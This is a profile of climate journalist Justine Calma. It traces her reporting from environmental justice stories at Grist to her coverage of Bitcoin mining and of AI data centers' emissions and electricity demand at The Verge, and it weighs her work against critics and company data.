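# Justine Calma: Climate Journalist and Reporter on the Environmental Footprint of AI

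## Training and environmental justice reporting, 2015 to 2019

Justine Calma is an American journalist who covers energy and the environment for The Verge, a technology news site. Her author page there listed her as senior science reporter as of 1 May 2026. She has reported on the emissions and electricity demand of data centers, and on the people who live near them. Data centers house the servers that store data and run computing jobs, including the training and use of AI models. Her work matters to the debate on AI's environmental footprint partly because she spent nearly two years covering environmental justice before she wrote about technology companies. Environmental justice is both the study of the unequal share of pollution and climate harm that poor communities and communities of color bear, and the movement against it. Ki'Amber Thompson explains in *Prisons, Policing, and Pollution*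 (2018) that the movement defines "environment" broadly, as the spaces where people live, work, play and pray. By that definition an overheated apartment is an environmental problem, and Calma's early stories seem to treat an unaffordable electricity bill as one too.

### From Columbia to Grist

Calma, a Manila native who immigrated to Los Angeles as a child, graduated from Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism in 2015, according to Erica Thompson's short trade-site notice, *Justine Calma joins The Verge* (2019). She studied investigative reporting there in the Toni Stabile program. In her own biography, Calma writes that she began reporting on climate when the Paris climate agreement was adopted in 2015 and has since worked on four continents.

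The next two years are harder to reconstruct. The Org's *Justine Calma*, a business directory profile, lists an undated fellowship in global health and climate reporting with the GroundTruth Project, a journalism nonprofit. Erica Thompson's notice gives the dates of Calma's freelancing as "from 2016 to 2016", which is either a misprint or a clumsy way to write 2016 alone. The dates are clearer for Inside Edition, a television newsmagazine, where she was a story coordinator from February to October 2017. She also held the Ida B. Wells fellowship at the Nation Institute's Investigative Fund. Her biographies don't date it either, but the Wilson Center's *Justine Calma* lists it beside her job at Grist, so the two probably overlapped or came close together.

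Grist is an online magazine about climate and the environment, and sources differ on when she started there. Erica Thompson gives May 2018 to August 2019. But Resilience's *How New York City is Tackling a Mental Health Crisis* (2018), a repost of one of her Grist stories, came out on 5 January and identifies her as the magazine's "justice fellow". In it she mentions first speaking to a source in early November, weeks after she left Inside Edition. She most likely joined as a fellow in late 2017 and took a staff job in May 2018, although Resilience still called her a fellow in 2019, which slightly weakens this inference.

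### Flooding, heat and traffic fumes

That January 2018 story is about Rockaway, a narrow peninsula in Queens that Hurricane Sandy flooded in October 2012. Five years later, adults there entered psychiatric hospitals at nearly double the rate for New York City as a whole, and Calma set out to explain why the harm had lasted. She interviewed a speech therapist who came home after the storm to a flooded and looted condominium, a high school student, a clinician, staff of a local group and a health department official. She reported that the city had fully repaired only one of the 33 public housing developments that Sandy damaged, and that work had gone slowest in Rockaway's poorer neighborhoods.

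The link between slow repairs and hospitalizations is weaker. One of the two major medical centers on the peninsula had closed months before the storm, and the peninsula's eastern end had already been poor for decades. According to the headline, Sandy spurred the crisis, but a single hospitalization rate is not enough evidence for that. In the text, Calma more carefully describes the slow recovery as one factor that could be responsible.

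Calma's *Heat Check* (2018), another repost from Grist on Resilience, opens with Ajohntae Dixon, a 15-year-old in Hunts Point in the Bronx who spent a July night in the hospital after an asthma attack in an apartment with no air conditioning. Calma asks why heat kills more people in some neighborhoods than in others a few miles away. She attributes this partly to tall buildings, dark roofs and black pavement, which absorb the sun's rays and make cities 2 to 8 degrees warmer than their surroundings. The effect is worse where industry has crowded out trees. Hunts Point has 13,000 residents, 98 percent of them people of color. It also has more than a dozen waste-transfer stations, the largest wholesale produce market in the world, and the trucks that serve them.

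The remaining reason is that many Hunts Point residents could afford neither an air conditioner nor the electricity to run it. Most heat deaths in the city happen in homes without air conditioning. Median household income in Hunts Point was slightly more than $22,000, and tenants in public housing had to apply for approval and then pay an annual fee for each air conditioner.

African Americans made up less than a quarter of the city's population but nearly half of its heat deaths between 2000 and 2012. Calma reported that the total number of deaths was disputed. The city attributed more than 100 deaths a year to heat, independent estimates ranged from 200 to more than 600, and the NYC Environmental Justice Alliance suspected an undercount. The NYC Health Department's *Neighborhood Health Action Centers in Brownsville, East Harlem, and Tremont* (2026) gives a much higher official figure of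 approximately 500 deaths each summer and notes that Black and Latino New Yorkers suffer disproportionately. Hotter summers may explain some of the increase, but such a large rise in eight years seems more likely to reflect a change in how the city counts heat deaths.

Calma also reported on New York's "cooling centers", the air-conditioned sites, usually libraries, recreation centers and senior centers, that the city opens during heat waves. The alliance had called around 50 of them and found 35 working as intended, more than a dozen without proper identification and another dozen closed. Those numbers add up to more than 50, so some centers must have been counted twice. The city's emergency management office replied that it had sent out signs before the summer and immediately removed any broken site from its online list. A survey by WE ACT for Environmental Justice, a group in West Harlem,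 found that half of the more than 500 residents it questioned in northern Manhattan had felt symptoms of heat sickness, and fewer than 20 percent had ever been to a cooling center. Calma also reported that the city had a $106-million plan to plant trees and paint roofs white, and that Hunts Point was one of three neighborhoods where volunteers and health workers would check on people at home.

Her February 2019 article for Grist on car pollution in California covers the same inequality but took much less legwork. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, had modeled fine particles from tailpipes and refueling in each census tract and combined the results with demographic data. Calma reported that Black and Latino residents were exposed to levels roughly 40 percent higher than white residents. The group's *Latinos and African-Americans in California Breathe about 40 Percent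 More Vehicle Pollution* (2019) gives the precise figures as 43 and 39 percent. Households with incomes under $20,000 were exposed to 25 percent more of this pollution than those with incomes over $200,000.

Judging by the summary in Grist's *Articles by Justine Calma*, she was most interested in the finding that people who drive less breathe in more pollution. Households without a car had exposure nearly 20 percent above the state average. The article relies entirely on the study and its author, David Reichmuth, partly through a press release, and includes no comment on the model from outside scientists.

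However, later research points the same way. Inside Climate News reported on a study that found California's vehicle rules had cut fine-particle emissions by 65 percent, while disparities in exposure held steady or grew for Hispanic, Black and Asian residents. The groups near the worst pollution saw the biggest absolute declines, so the remaining gap is presumably relative. Calma had already written about a starker version of the problem in a 2018 article on California's cap-and-trade program, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. According to the summary in Grist's listing, overall emissions had dropped, but some vulnerable communities were getting more air pollution than ever, which a reporter looking only at the total would miss.

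### Solar power and the utility bill

After reporting on exposure to pollution, Calma wrote in September 2018 about who can afford solar power. The article, which Mother Jones republished as *Solar Power Isn't Just for the Rich (Anymore)* (2018), concerns "community solar", which lets people buy into a solar farm without putting panels on their own roofs. A company or a group of residents builds the farm and feeds its output into the local power grid. The utility links each customer's subscription to an electricity account, and subscribers get credits on their bills for the power the farm produces. In New York the typical saving was about 10 percent.

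A home solar system cost between $10,000 and $25,000, and about half of Americans could not install one because they rented or had a small or shady roof. In 2014, less than 4 percent of New York's solar installations benefited households with incomes below $40,000. Calma asked a developer, one of his subscribers, a Columbia professor and three advocates whether the new model would reach those households.

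Some solar developers in New York charged a membership fee. The state was also replacing a simple credit for surplus power with a formula that had many variables, and Kartik Amarnath of the NYC Environmental Justice Alliance objected that nobody could predict what solar power would be worth at a given site. Residents were wary because other energy companies had promised them cheap renewable power and then overcharged them. Luis Pineiro, operations manager of the developer OnForce Solar, had dropped credit checks and contracts to make it easier to sign up. The projects were still very small. OnForce's first site could power up to 75 homes, and all of New York's planned sites together would generate about one-thirtieth of the output of a typical coal plant.

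Calma ended the article with a more ambitious idea. UPROSE, a Latino community organization in Brooklyn, wanted residents of Sunset Park to own part of a solar facility and have a say in how it ran and who benefited. This version of community solar most interested Calma's sources in the environmental justice movement, but it took nearly eight years after her article to reach construction. *Community Solar Puts People in Charge* (Rosen, 2026) reports that a 685-kilowatt array was under construction in April 2026 on a roof in a city-owned industrial park, with the city's economic development corporation and two other partners in the venture. Community solar had meanwhile caught on in New York State, which had built more than 1,300 projects by March 2025, the most of any state.

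### Who gets a say

Calma's reporting on power extended from ownership in Sunset Park to the courts and Congress. Around April 2018, Grist published her article *When criminal justice and environmental justice collide*, about Siwatu-Salama Ra, a 26-year-old activist from Detroit. Ra had represented her city at the Paris climate talks and had worked to hold an oil refinery and a trash incinerator accountable for their emissions. A judge had just sentenced her, when she was seven months pregnant, to a mandatory two years in prison for felony assault and firearm possession.

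According to the article, another woman rammed Ra's car during an argument while Ra's toddler was inside, then aimed her own car at Ra's mother, and Ra took out an unloaded, registered gun. The other woman called the police first, so the authorities treated Ra as the assailant. Michigan's self-defense law could have protected Ra only if jurors believed she had been afraid. Ra told the court that the jurors could not imagine a Black woman "being scared — only mad".

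Calma gave two statistics as background to the case: Black Americans are 75 percent more likely than others to live in neighborhoods that border refineries, and Black women are four times as likely as white women to go to prison. These figures cannot show that race decided the verdict, and the article relies heavily on Ra's side for its account of the quarrel. Calma interviewed Ra's mother and a fellow organizer and quoted a supportive statement from the Sierra Club, but included no one speaking for the prosecution or the other woman. Ra won her appeal in August 2019 and her full freedom in February 2020, according to Grassroots Global Justice Alliance's *DemilitaRISE Organizer*, a profile from within her own movement. The article was also early in connecting environmental justice with prisons and policing. About two months later, Ki'Amber Thompson was still arguing that conversations about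 environmental justice rarely dealt with either.

The Green New Deal, a plan to move the United States off fossil fuels while creating jobs and reducing poverty, raised the issue of consultation nationally. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had promoted it since November 2018. In *Something Old, Something New*, reposted by Resilience on 10 January 2019, Calma asked indigenous, labor and environmental justice leaders what the plan would need to keep its promises. The Climate Justice Alliance, a network of more than 60 organizations, complained that its communities had not known about the launch or had any part in it. Its leaders wanted town halls with interpreters. Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network asked for face-to-face meetings, and labor organizers wanted jobs that could support a family.

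The sharpest disagreement was over what counts as clean energy. Some states classify garbage incineration as "renewable," though it pollutes the air nearby. Uranium mining and large dams have destroyed indigenous people's homes and flooded their land. The alliance also wanted to exclude carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide after a plant has produced it, because it does not address the root causes of warming.

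Varshini Prakash, a founder of Sunrise and one of the people under criticism, told Calma that the critiques were "fully valid" and blamed a very tight timetable. The draft was already changing, with new clauses on tribal sovereignty and the right to unionize. Grist later updated the article to report a meeting between Ocasio-Cortez and the alliance.

The formal resolution followed in February. Calma's first report on it was fairly warm, saying the plan seemed to have won over many wary environmentalists, according to the summary in Resilience's *Justine Calma*. She then wrote a more critical article about wording that left room for energy sources that had harmed vulnerable communities, according to Grist's listing. Grist's *Green New Deal leaves nuclear option on table* gives the political reason for that wording. Some 600 environmental groups had demanded a ban on nuclear power, but keeping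 nuclear power and carbon capture as options likely won the support of several Democratic senators.

The same few organizations recur in these stories. The NYC Environmental Justice Alliance appears in both the heat and the solar articles, and Elizabeth Yeampierre, who speaks for the Climate Justice Alliance on the Green New Deal, also runs UPROSE. These contacts gave Calma access to people national coverage tended to leave out. They also led to stories that advocates often framed, and the articles vary a good deal in how well they present the other side.

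By 2019 she was also writing about large companies and their customers. Grist lists her articles on National Grid, a utility that told New York City customers to support a new pipeline or get no new service, and on the environmental consequences of Amazon's Prime Day sale. That August she moved to The Verge.

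## Climate and energy reporting at The Verge

The Verge hired Calma as a science reporter on the environment beat, with a focus on climate change, according to Erica Thompson's notice of August 2019. Thompson didn't mention energy, but Calma describes her beat in her own biography as "clean energy and the environment". It isn't clear when the beat changed, or whether it ever formally did, but by the autumn of 2021 she was already writing at length about power lines and a gas plant. She has also taught a nonfiction climate writing class in the MFA program at the City College of New York.

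Calma writes both long articles for The Verge, some of which she reports on site and photographs herself, and posts of a few sentences. The posts suit the home page The Verge introduced in 2022, which the site described in an Online News Association awards entry as mixing quick posts with links to full stories. Her opinions are easiest to see in these posts, many of which pass on another outlet's reporting with a comment. In one, she relays ProPublica's report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost more than 400 people, mostly safety staff, and points out that Silicon Valley is promoting new reactors at the same time. In another, about a $100 million project against methane and similar pollutants that Google and Amazon had joined, she objects that any company serious about climate change still has to deal with its carbon emissions.

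### A gas plant in New Orleans East

On 29 August 2021, Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines that bring electricity into New Orleans. Widespread outages lasted 11 days, with temperatures in the nineties. The coroner attributed nine of the city's 14 deaths from Ida to heat during the blackout. Calma wrote about the aftermath in The Verge's *Power Shift*, which *The Best American Science and Nature Writing* reprinted in its 2022 edition.

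The article is about New Orleans East, a large district with many middle-class Black families and one of the most concentrated Vietnamese communities outside Vietnam. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, city officials proposed letting much of it return to wetlands. Public outrage stopped that plan, but the city then opened a landfill there without a clay liner. The landfill took in about 150,000 tons of garbage in four months before residents got it shut down. About a decade later, Entergy, the local utility, proposed building a gas-fired power station there.

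Residents such as Dawn Hebert and Marcia McWilliams wanted solar and wind power instead. They expected the plant to pollute the air and raise their bills, and they didn't think the city needed it. Other critics said the money should go into the aging power lines, which storms hit first. The way American utilities make money was part of the obstacle, because regulation generally rewards a utility more for new capital investment, such as a power plant, than for maintaining old lines. Akshaya Jha, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made the same point in an earlier Verge report on the plant. Entergy denied having any such incentive and told Calma it had spent $3.9 billion on transmission and distribution between 2016 and 2020.

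The Lens, a local news site, revealed that an Entergy subcontractor had paid actors $60 to $200 each to pose as supporters of the plant at city council meetings. The city fined Entergy $5 million. The council approved the plant in 2018 anyway, and it opened in 2020 at a cost of $210 million.

Entergy had promoted the plant as a local source of power that would help keep the lights on. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. This one could start on its own, which is called a "black start", but it didn't do so after Ida. Entergy's local chief executive, Deanna Rodriguez, told the council that it was quicker and safer to repair one transmission line first and use its power to start the plant. Even then, the plant could meet just under 12 percent of the city's needs, and hospitals and other critical sites got power first. McWilliams, who lived less than six miles from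 the plant, waited a week for electricity.

Ida supports the residents' complaint about how Entergy spent its money more strongly than it supports solar power in general. A black start would not have helped homes whose local lines were down, and neither would a solar farm. Calma writes that panels help in a blackout only if they come with batteries, and that neighborhoods also need sturdier local lines. One of her examples is Devin De Wulf, who kept his refrigerator and fans running on solar power and batteries and ran an extension cord to a neighbor's oxygen machine. She also describes microgrids, local networks of panels and batteries that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. In 2017, two national laboratories identified them as an option for the city.

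Calma gives Entergy's side more space in the article than she usually gave the other side in her Grist stories. She includes its claim that the plant "did what it was designed to do" and its complaint that inaccurate reporting had misled residents. She also attended a council committee meeting that September, where members considered measures to investigate the outages, audit Entergy and study ending its monopoly. Rodriguez and her colleagues walked out when public comment began, and the council had to call them back.

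The residents later got some of what they asked for, on a small scale. Canary Media's *A grassroots coalition turns to solar and batteries* describes a $13.8 million project to equip 24 churches and community centers in Louisiana, 16 of them in New Orleans. Latitude Media's *Inside the community push for a VPP in New Orleans* reports that Together New Orleans, the group behind the project, also took the council a plan for a virtual power plant, which coordinates many small batteries so they work like one power station.

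### Who stays after a disaster

Calma's podcast, *Hell or High Water: When Disaster Hits Home*, applies the same approach to six places. Vox Media and Audible made the series, and its main question, according to Audible's *Hell or High Water Trailer* (2023), is what decides "who stays, who goes, and what we do with what's left". The episodes cover vanishing land on Isle de Jean Charles in Louisiana, heat in Phoenix, fire in Greenville, California, water in Miami, lava on Hawaii's Big Island and building too close to the sea in South Carolina's Sea Islands. They run from 28 to 41 minutes, according to American Airlines' entertainment listing. Climate change doesn't cause lava flows, so the series is really about how communities live with danger. The Phoenix episode, "Heat Divides", seems closest to her earlier work on heat in the Bronx.

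### A restored forest in Costa Rica

In 2024 Calma published a three-part series from Costa Rica, with support from the International Center for Journalists and a local outlet, Punto y Aparte. One part follows Doris Ríos, an Indigenous Cabécar leader who is replanting land her people took back from a ranching company. Another is about what comes next for Costa Rica, which already gets about 99 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. The best known is The Verge's *They turned cattle ranches into tropical forest — then climate change hit* (2024), which won a 2025 award from Covering Climate Now, an organization that promotes climate journalism. The judges, who chose from more than 1,200 entries, called the story "urgent" because most countries have promised similar restoration, according to Covering Climate Now's *The 2025 CCNow Journalism Awards* (2025).

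The forest is in the Area de Conservación Guanacaste, 163,000 hectares of protected land in northwestern Costa Rica. Calma walked through it with Daniel Janzen and Winnie Hallwachs, married ecologists who have worked there since the 1960s and 1970s. Ranchers had burned the land since the 1600s to keep trees out of their pastures. The grass they wanted for cattle dried out and fed new fires, which killed young trees and left room for more grass. Janzen and Hallwachs set out to break that cycle in 1985. They helped plan the expansion of a national park, hired former ranch hands as firefighters and, over 30 years, raised enough money to buy more than 350 farms and ranches. Once the fires stopped, the dry forest grew back without planting, as seeds blew in from the surviving woodland and the first trees attracted animals that carried more. Falling beef prices and a national ban on deforestation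 also helped, so other places may not get the same result from fire control alone.

The dry season is now about two months longer than when Janzen arrived. A heavy rain can bring out leaves and insects too early, and if the rain stops, the leaves die and the insects starve. Janzen and Hallwachs photographed moths on a lit white sheet at the same cliff in 1984, 1995, 2007 and 2019. Moths nearly covered the sheet in the first picture and speckled it in the last. Four nights are a small sample, and weather and moonlight also affect how many moths come to a lamp. The couple's decades of observation are stronger evidence, but Calma includes no outside scientist's view on how much of the decline is due to climate change. The couple have little patience for that kind of question, and in a 2021 paper they compared further academic study of climate impacts in the area to buying "more and fancier thermometers"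 for a burning house.

The article also covers the coral off the coast. María Marta Chavarría, who coordinates field research in the conservation area, had watched it bleach in water so hot it felt like soup. Bleaching happens when stressed corals expel the algae that give them color and energy, and can kill them if it lasts. Chavarría wanted to restore the reef and find out which corals could best survive the heat, but hadn't found funding. One colony had stayed pink, and she told Calma it gave her hope. She had made more progress on land, replanting mangroves with local women on a former salt flat.

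### Bitcoin mining and the power grid

Calma's reporting on cryptocurrency mining is closest to her later work on AI. It received an honorable mention in the Society of Environmental Journalists' 2023 awards. That year's contest covered stories from February 2022 through March 2023 and drew a record 589 entries, according to the society's *Winners* (2023).

Mining uses so much electricity because of how Bitcoin keeps its records. Computers around the world, rather than a bank, maintain the list of transactions. They compete to add the next batch, or "block", and the winner receives new coins and fees. Each computer combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. The computer wins if the output is below a set target. If not, it changes the number and tries again, because nobody knows a better method than guessing.

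The output can take 2^256 values, so with a target of T each guess has a chance of about T/2^256 of succeeding. If all the miners together make H guesses per second, a block takes on average 2^256/(T × H) seconds. Bitcoin's software adjusts T every 2,016 blocks to keep that time near ten minutes. When miners add machines, H rises, the software lowers T, and blocks soon arrive at the old pace, but the network uses more electricity.

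If the coin's price doubles, miners can therefore spend roughly twice as much before the least profitable of them loses money. More efficient machines don't necessarily reduce total energy use, since miners can use the savings to run more of them. In a short post for The Verge, Calma asks what soaring Bitcoin prices mean for the power grid and the environment, and links to an interview she gave to KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, about mining's energy use and environmental effects.

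The pollution depends on which power plants supply the miners. The best-known American dispute over this concerned Greenidge, a former coal plant on Seneca Lake in New York. Greenidge had been running on gas as a "peaker", like the plant in New Orleans, until its owner began mining Bitcoin there in March 2020, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Bitcoin Miners Are Buying Up Power Plants*. A peaker normally runs only when demand is high. The mine ran around the clock, as Gothamist's *A Bitcoin mining operation in the Finger Lakes* (2022) reported, and critics and state officials said that the plant conflicted with New York's climate law. Burning gas for more hours produces more emissions, even if the plant is no dirtier than before. Greenidge fits the broader charge in *Cleaning Up Crypto*, by Earthjustice, which campaigns against the industry, that mining gives old fossil fuel plants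 a new life. The German broadcaster DW found that some of the 300 people in the nearby village of Dresden couldn't stand the plant's constant drone.

The effect on the national grid is harder to judge. Inside Climate News reported that the US Energy Information Administration put cryptocurrency's share of the country's electricity use at between 0.6 and 2.3 percent, a nearly fourfold range. Even an exact national figure would be little help in judging the strain on a region where many miners had settled. The Department of Energy, which includes the agency, tried to get better numbers by surveying the miners. Calma wrote in her post that a legal battle had ended the survey. Inside Climate News described a survey as still under way, so the two may have been writing about different stages of the effort.

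She asks several of the same questions in her work on AI, including how much electricity the computers use and whether demand for computing is changing which power plants get built or kept open. She also asks what happens to other customers on the grid, for instance in a post on her author page about a small utility at Lake Tahoe that has to find a new power source as data center demand soars. Her crypto reporting may have led her to these questions, but that is an inference. Her biography lists that reporting as a separate achievement, and "Power Shift" could just as easily have prompted the question about other customers.

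The comparison also has limits. A Bitcoin mine can shut down when power is scarce and lose only some income, but a data center that is answering users' requests can't stop as easily. The federal government had to ask miners how much electricity they used, while Google, one of the largest builders of AI data centers, publishes its own emissions every year.

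## Reporting on AI companies' emissions and energy demand

Calma was already writing about AI's electricity use in the week that crypto miners won a pause in the federal survey. Her post "AI is making data centers more power hungry" has no date, but it appears just above one about a wildfire then burning in the Texas Panhandle, which places it around 28 February 2024. She cites a New York Times report that AI is increasing data centers' energy use and making it harder for companies to meet their sustainability goals. She also cites a real estate report's estimate that the data centers then under construction across North America might eventually use as much power each year as metropolitan San Francisco. The post is only a few sentences long and may not be her first on the subject. Four months later, she was able to use a company's own figures.

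### Google's 2030 target

In *Google's carbon footprint balloons in its Gemini AI era* (2 July 2024), Calma compared Google's latest environmental report with the company's promise to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030. Emissions had instead risen by 48 percent since 2019. In 2023 the company produced 14.3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, 13 percent more than in 2022.

Google would have had to cut its 2023 emissions by about two-thirds in seven years to meet its target. The article doesn't include this figure, but it can be calculated from the ones given. If 14.3 million tons is 48 percent above the baseline, the baseline is 14.3/1.48, or about 9.7 million tons, and the target is half of that, about 4.8 million.

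Google attributed the 13 percent increase mainly to data center energy use and supply chain emissions, which come from making and moving what it buys. Electricity, mostly for data centers, added nearly a million tons in 2023, or roughly 60 percent of the total increase of about 1.6 million tons.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. Google's data centers also run Search, YouTube and its cloud business, and the company released Gemini only in December 2023. In the passage Calma quotes from the report, Google warns that future emissions cuts "may be challenging" as it puts more AI into its products. The headline's "Gemini AI era" therefore describes when Google published the figures better than it describes what caused them.

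Calma also compares Google's emissions with those of 38 gas-fired power plants. That is about 376,000 tons per plant, roughly what a 110-megawatt gas plant would emit if it ran all year. Many gas plants are much larger, so readers who picture 38 large ones will overestimate the total.

### Which emissions count

A year later, Google reported a lower total because it had changed what it counted. The Verge's *Google's carbon emissions went up again as its AI push continues*, by Calma's colleague Emma Roth, reports 11.5 million tons for 2024, up 51 percent since 2019. That figure covers what Google calls "ambition-based" emissions, which leave out some supply chain pollution that it considers peripheral or beyond its control, including certain purchased goods and its food programs. Roth found the full total, 15.2 million tons, in a table in the appendix, so the new measure left out 3.7 million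 tons, nearly a quarter. The new measure also implies a lower baseline, which is why the percentage increase hardly changed.

Google's next report, published on 30 June 2026, put its ambition-based emissions for 2025 at about 14.5 million tons, according to the trade article *Google's Carbon Emissions Fall, But AI Makes Its Net-Zero "Moonshoot" Goal Harder*. That was 18 percent more than in 2024 and 81 percent more than in 2019. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the reported totals and percentages.

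| Year covered | Reported total (million tons) | Rise since 2019 | Implied 2019 baseline | Implied 2030 target | Cut still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 14.3 | 48% | 9.7 | 4.8 | 66% |
| 2024 | 11.5 | 51% | 7.6 | 3.8 | 67% |
| 2025 | 14.5 | 81% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 72% |

Google's totals for 2023 and 2025 aren't comparable, though they look almost the same, because Google counted more of its supply chain in 2023. It also seems to have revised its earlier figures in the 2026 report, since an 18 percent rise to 14.5 million tons implies 12.3 million for 2024, not 11.5 million. The full inventory for 2025, in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, adds up to 18.8 million tons.

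Even the full inventory depends on how Google counts emissions from its electricity. The "market-based" method credits a company for the renewable power it has contracted to buy. The "location-based" method uses the average mix of power plants on the grids where the company operates. For 2025, Ernst & Young list 2.8 million tons by the market-based method and 15.1 million by the location-based method, almost entirely from purchased electricity. In North America, the location-based figure is about 15 times the market-based one. In Asia, the two are fairly close because Google has much less clean power under contract there.

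The market-based method has merit because long-term contracts can finance wind and solar farms that would otherwise not be built. But Google matches its purchases to its consumption over a year, so surplus solar power at noon can offset gas power at night. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that the company has begun using certificates that match purchases to consumption hour by hour, although few are available yet.

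The choice of method also affects what appears to drive the increase. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), writes that operational emissions fell by 2 percent in 2025 while electricity demand rose by 37 percent and supply chain emissions by 25 percent. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* accordingly attributes the overall rise in emissions, the largest Google has reported in one year, mostly to making chips, servers and other AI hardware.

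This explanation differs from the one in Calma's 2024 article, but it holds only for market-based figures. Joshi (2026) noted in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* that Google's electricity use rose from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours. At the average emission rate of Google's grids, those 12 extra terawatt-hours would add about 4 million tons of emissions, probably more than the growth in supply-chain emissions.

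Other companies are in a similar position. Calma noted in her 2024 article that Microsoft's emissions were about 30 percent higher in its 2023 fiscal year than in 2020. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*, Amazon's emissions had risen 58 percent since 2019 by its latest report, and emissions at both Amazon and Google are now growing faster than sales. These numbers support Calma's March 2026 comment about the methane project that companies serious about climate change must still cut their carbon dioxide emissions.

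### Is AI worth the electricity?

Calma discussed the broader issue in *AI has a climate problem — but so does all of tech* (1 August 2024), an episode of Decoder, the podcast hosted by The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel. Patel argued in his introduction that almost everything online now depends on data centers, so anyone who objects to AI on climate grounds might also have to object to TikTok, YouTube and video games. He added that Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, drew about as much power as a high-end gaming card.

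Calma's answer to Patel was mostly about timing. She said data centers used about 2 percent of the world's electricity and 4 percent of America's, but the grid was "already operating on a razor blade". Utilities have to match supply to demand at every moment and have little storage, so even a few percent of extra demand matters, especially where data centers cluster, as in Virginia. A utility that can't keep up may delay closing a coal plant or build a new gas plant, just when climate targets require moving away from both fuels.

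A month earlier she had put the global share at around 1 percent. The higher figure probably includes cryptocurrency mining. In both places she cited an International Energy Agency forecast that AI could use ten times as much electricity in 2026 as in 2023, but she didn't say how much it used in 2023. On the podcast she also gave the agency's range for all data centers, 160 to 590 additional terawatt-hours by 2026, the upper end of which is roughly Germany's entire electricity demand.

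Patel also asked why people welcome electric cars, which strain the grid too. Calma replied that an electric car replaces gasoline and that demand from cars should grow more steadily. The distinction is good, but it concerns how fast demand grows and what it displaces, so it would apply equally to a video service that expanded as quickly. She thought regulators should hold the whole economy to science-based targets rather than single out AI, and she considered it an open question which uses of AI justify their environmental impact. She would be "super excited" about nuclear fusion but didn't expect it to solve the most urgent problems.

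Calma has also written, more briefly, about ways AI might help. In a late 2024 post, she reported that a Google DeepMind model had outperformed traditional weather forecasting, including on extreme weather, cyclone tracks and wind power production. She quoted a meteorologist who had called it "a big deal". Better wind forecasts would help grid operators plan, which bears directly on the problem she described to Patel. She has also covered Microsoft's interest in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance and could reduce waste inside data centers. That would only lower the cost of computing, while better forecasts would benefit everyone else.

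Google's Brandt makes a much larger claim, estimating that nine of the company's products helped others avoid 41 million tons of emissions in 2025, about three times Google's own. The figure is closer to twice Google's full emissions inventory. The products include thermostats and driving directions, so the estimate is a poor justification for the electricity that chatbots use. UN climate chief Simon Stiell rejected this kind of argument in November 2026: "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now."

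### Five drops of water

Some critics say that journalists report enormous totals for data centers without context and give readers the impression that their own chatbot use does serious harm. The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* describes a widely shared headline that equated planned American data centers with 24 million cars, based on a misreading of a study. The blogger Andy Masley argues in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* that using a chatbot is nearly incapable of raising a person's emissions noticeably.

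The figures for text prompts support him. Google announced in August 2025 that a median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, according to CBS News. A hundred Gemini prompts a day would use about 9 kilowatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what an average American home uses. Generating video, or running an AI agent for hours, uses far more energy.

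One of Calma's own articles drew this criticism. In *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Calma reported Google's estimates near the top, including 0.26 milliliters of water and 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, and then asked two researchers what was missing. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies data centers' energy demand, objected that Google had counted the water that cools its servers but not the water that power plants use to generate their electricity, and that it had given only market-based emissions. "They're just hiding the critical information," Ren said.

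Masley responded with *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. He doesn't name Calma and writes that he doesn't "want to single out the specific reporter", but she is easy to identify because he quotes the article's headline and her biography. His main complaint is that she never tells readers how much water Google left out. He estimates this amount by multiplying 0.3 watt-hours by a national estimate of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour at power plants, which gives 1.36 milliliters. Adding the cooling water brings the total to 1.62 milliliters, or 32 drops. With Google's exact figure of 0.24 watt-hours, the total would be about 1.3 milliliters, or 26 drops. Both totals are about a millionth of an average American's daily water footprint, as Masley calculates it.

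Masley is right that the article gives readers 50 milliliters, the high end of the earlier estimates, but no corrected figure for Gemini to compare it with. A similar calculation for carbon would also have helped. At the location-based average for Google's grids in 2025, a prompt would cause about 0.08 grams of emissions, nearly three times Google's estimate and still very little. But Masley agrees with Ren that Google's comparison with the earlier research was misleading, and he doesn't blame the reporter for the headline.

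Calma's wider point was that Google's total emissions kept rising even though it had cut the electricity used per prompt by a factor of 33 in a year. She cites the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. The rise in emissions is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, and much of the increase came from Google's supply chain. Her view of individual users is closer to Masley's than his post suggests. A year earlier, she had told Patel that the concern was giant new data centers, "not necessarily what you're doing in your home".

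The objection applies to some of her other work more than the rest. The February 2024 post is a fair example of what the critics dislike, because it makes a comparison to San Francisco but gives no figure in terawatt-hours. The Google article does better, since it includes the company's target, its past emissions and data centers' share of global electricity. It could have added that 14.3 million tons is about 0.04 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

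### The scale in 2026

The most detailed estimate of the national total appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Harvard researchers studied 403 "hyperscale" data centers, the largest class, which run cloud services as well as AI. Dominici (2026), the senior author, explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that no public list existed, so the team compiled its own and checked every site against satellite images. They modeled each site's electricity use between May 2024 and April 2025 under several assumptions about how hard it was running. They assigned emissions according to the power plants on each site's regional grid, which makes this a location-based estimate.

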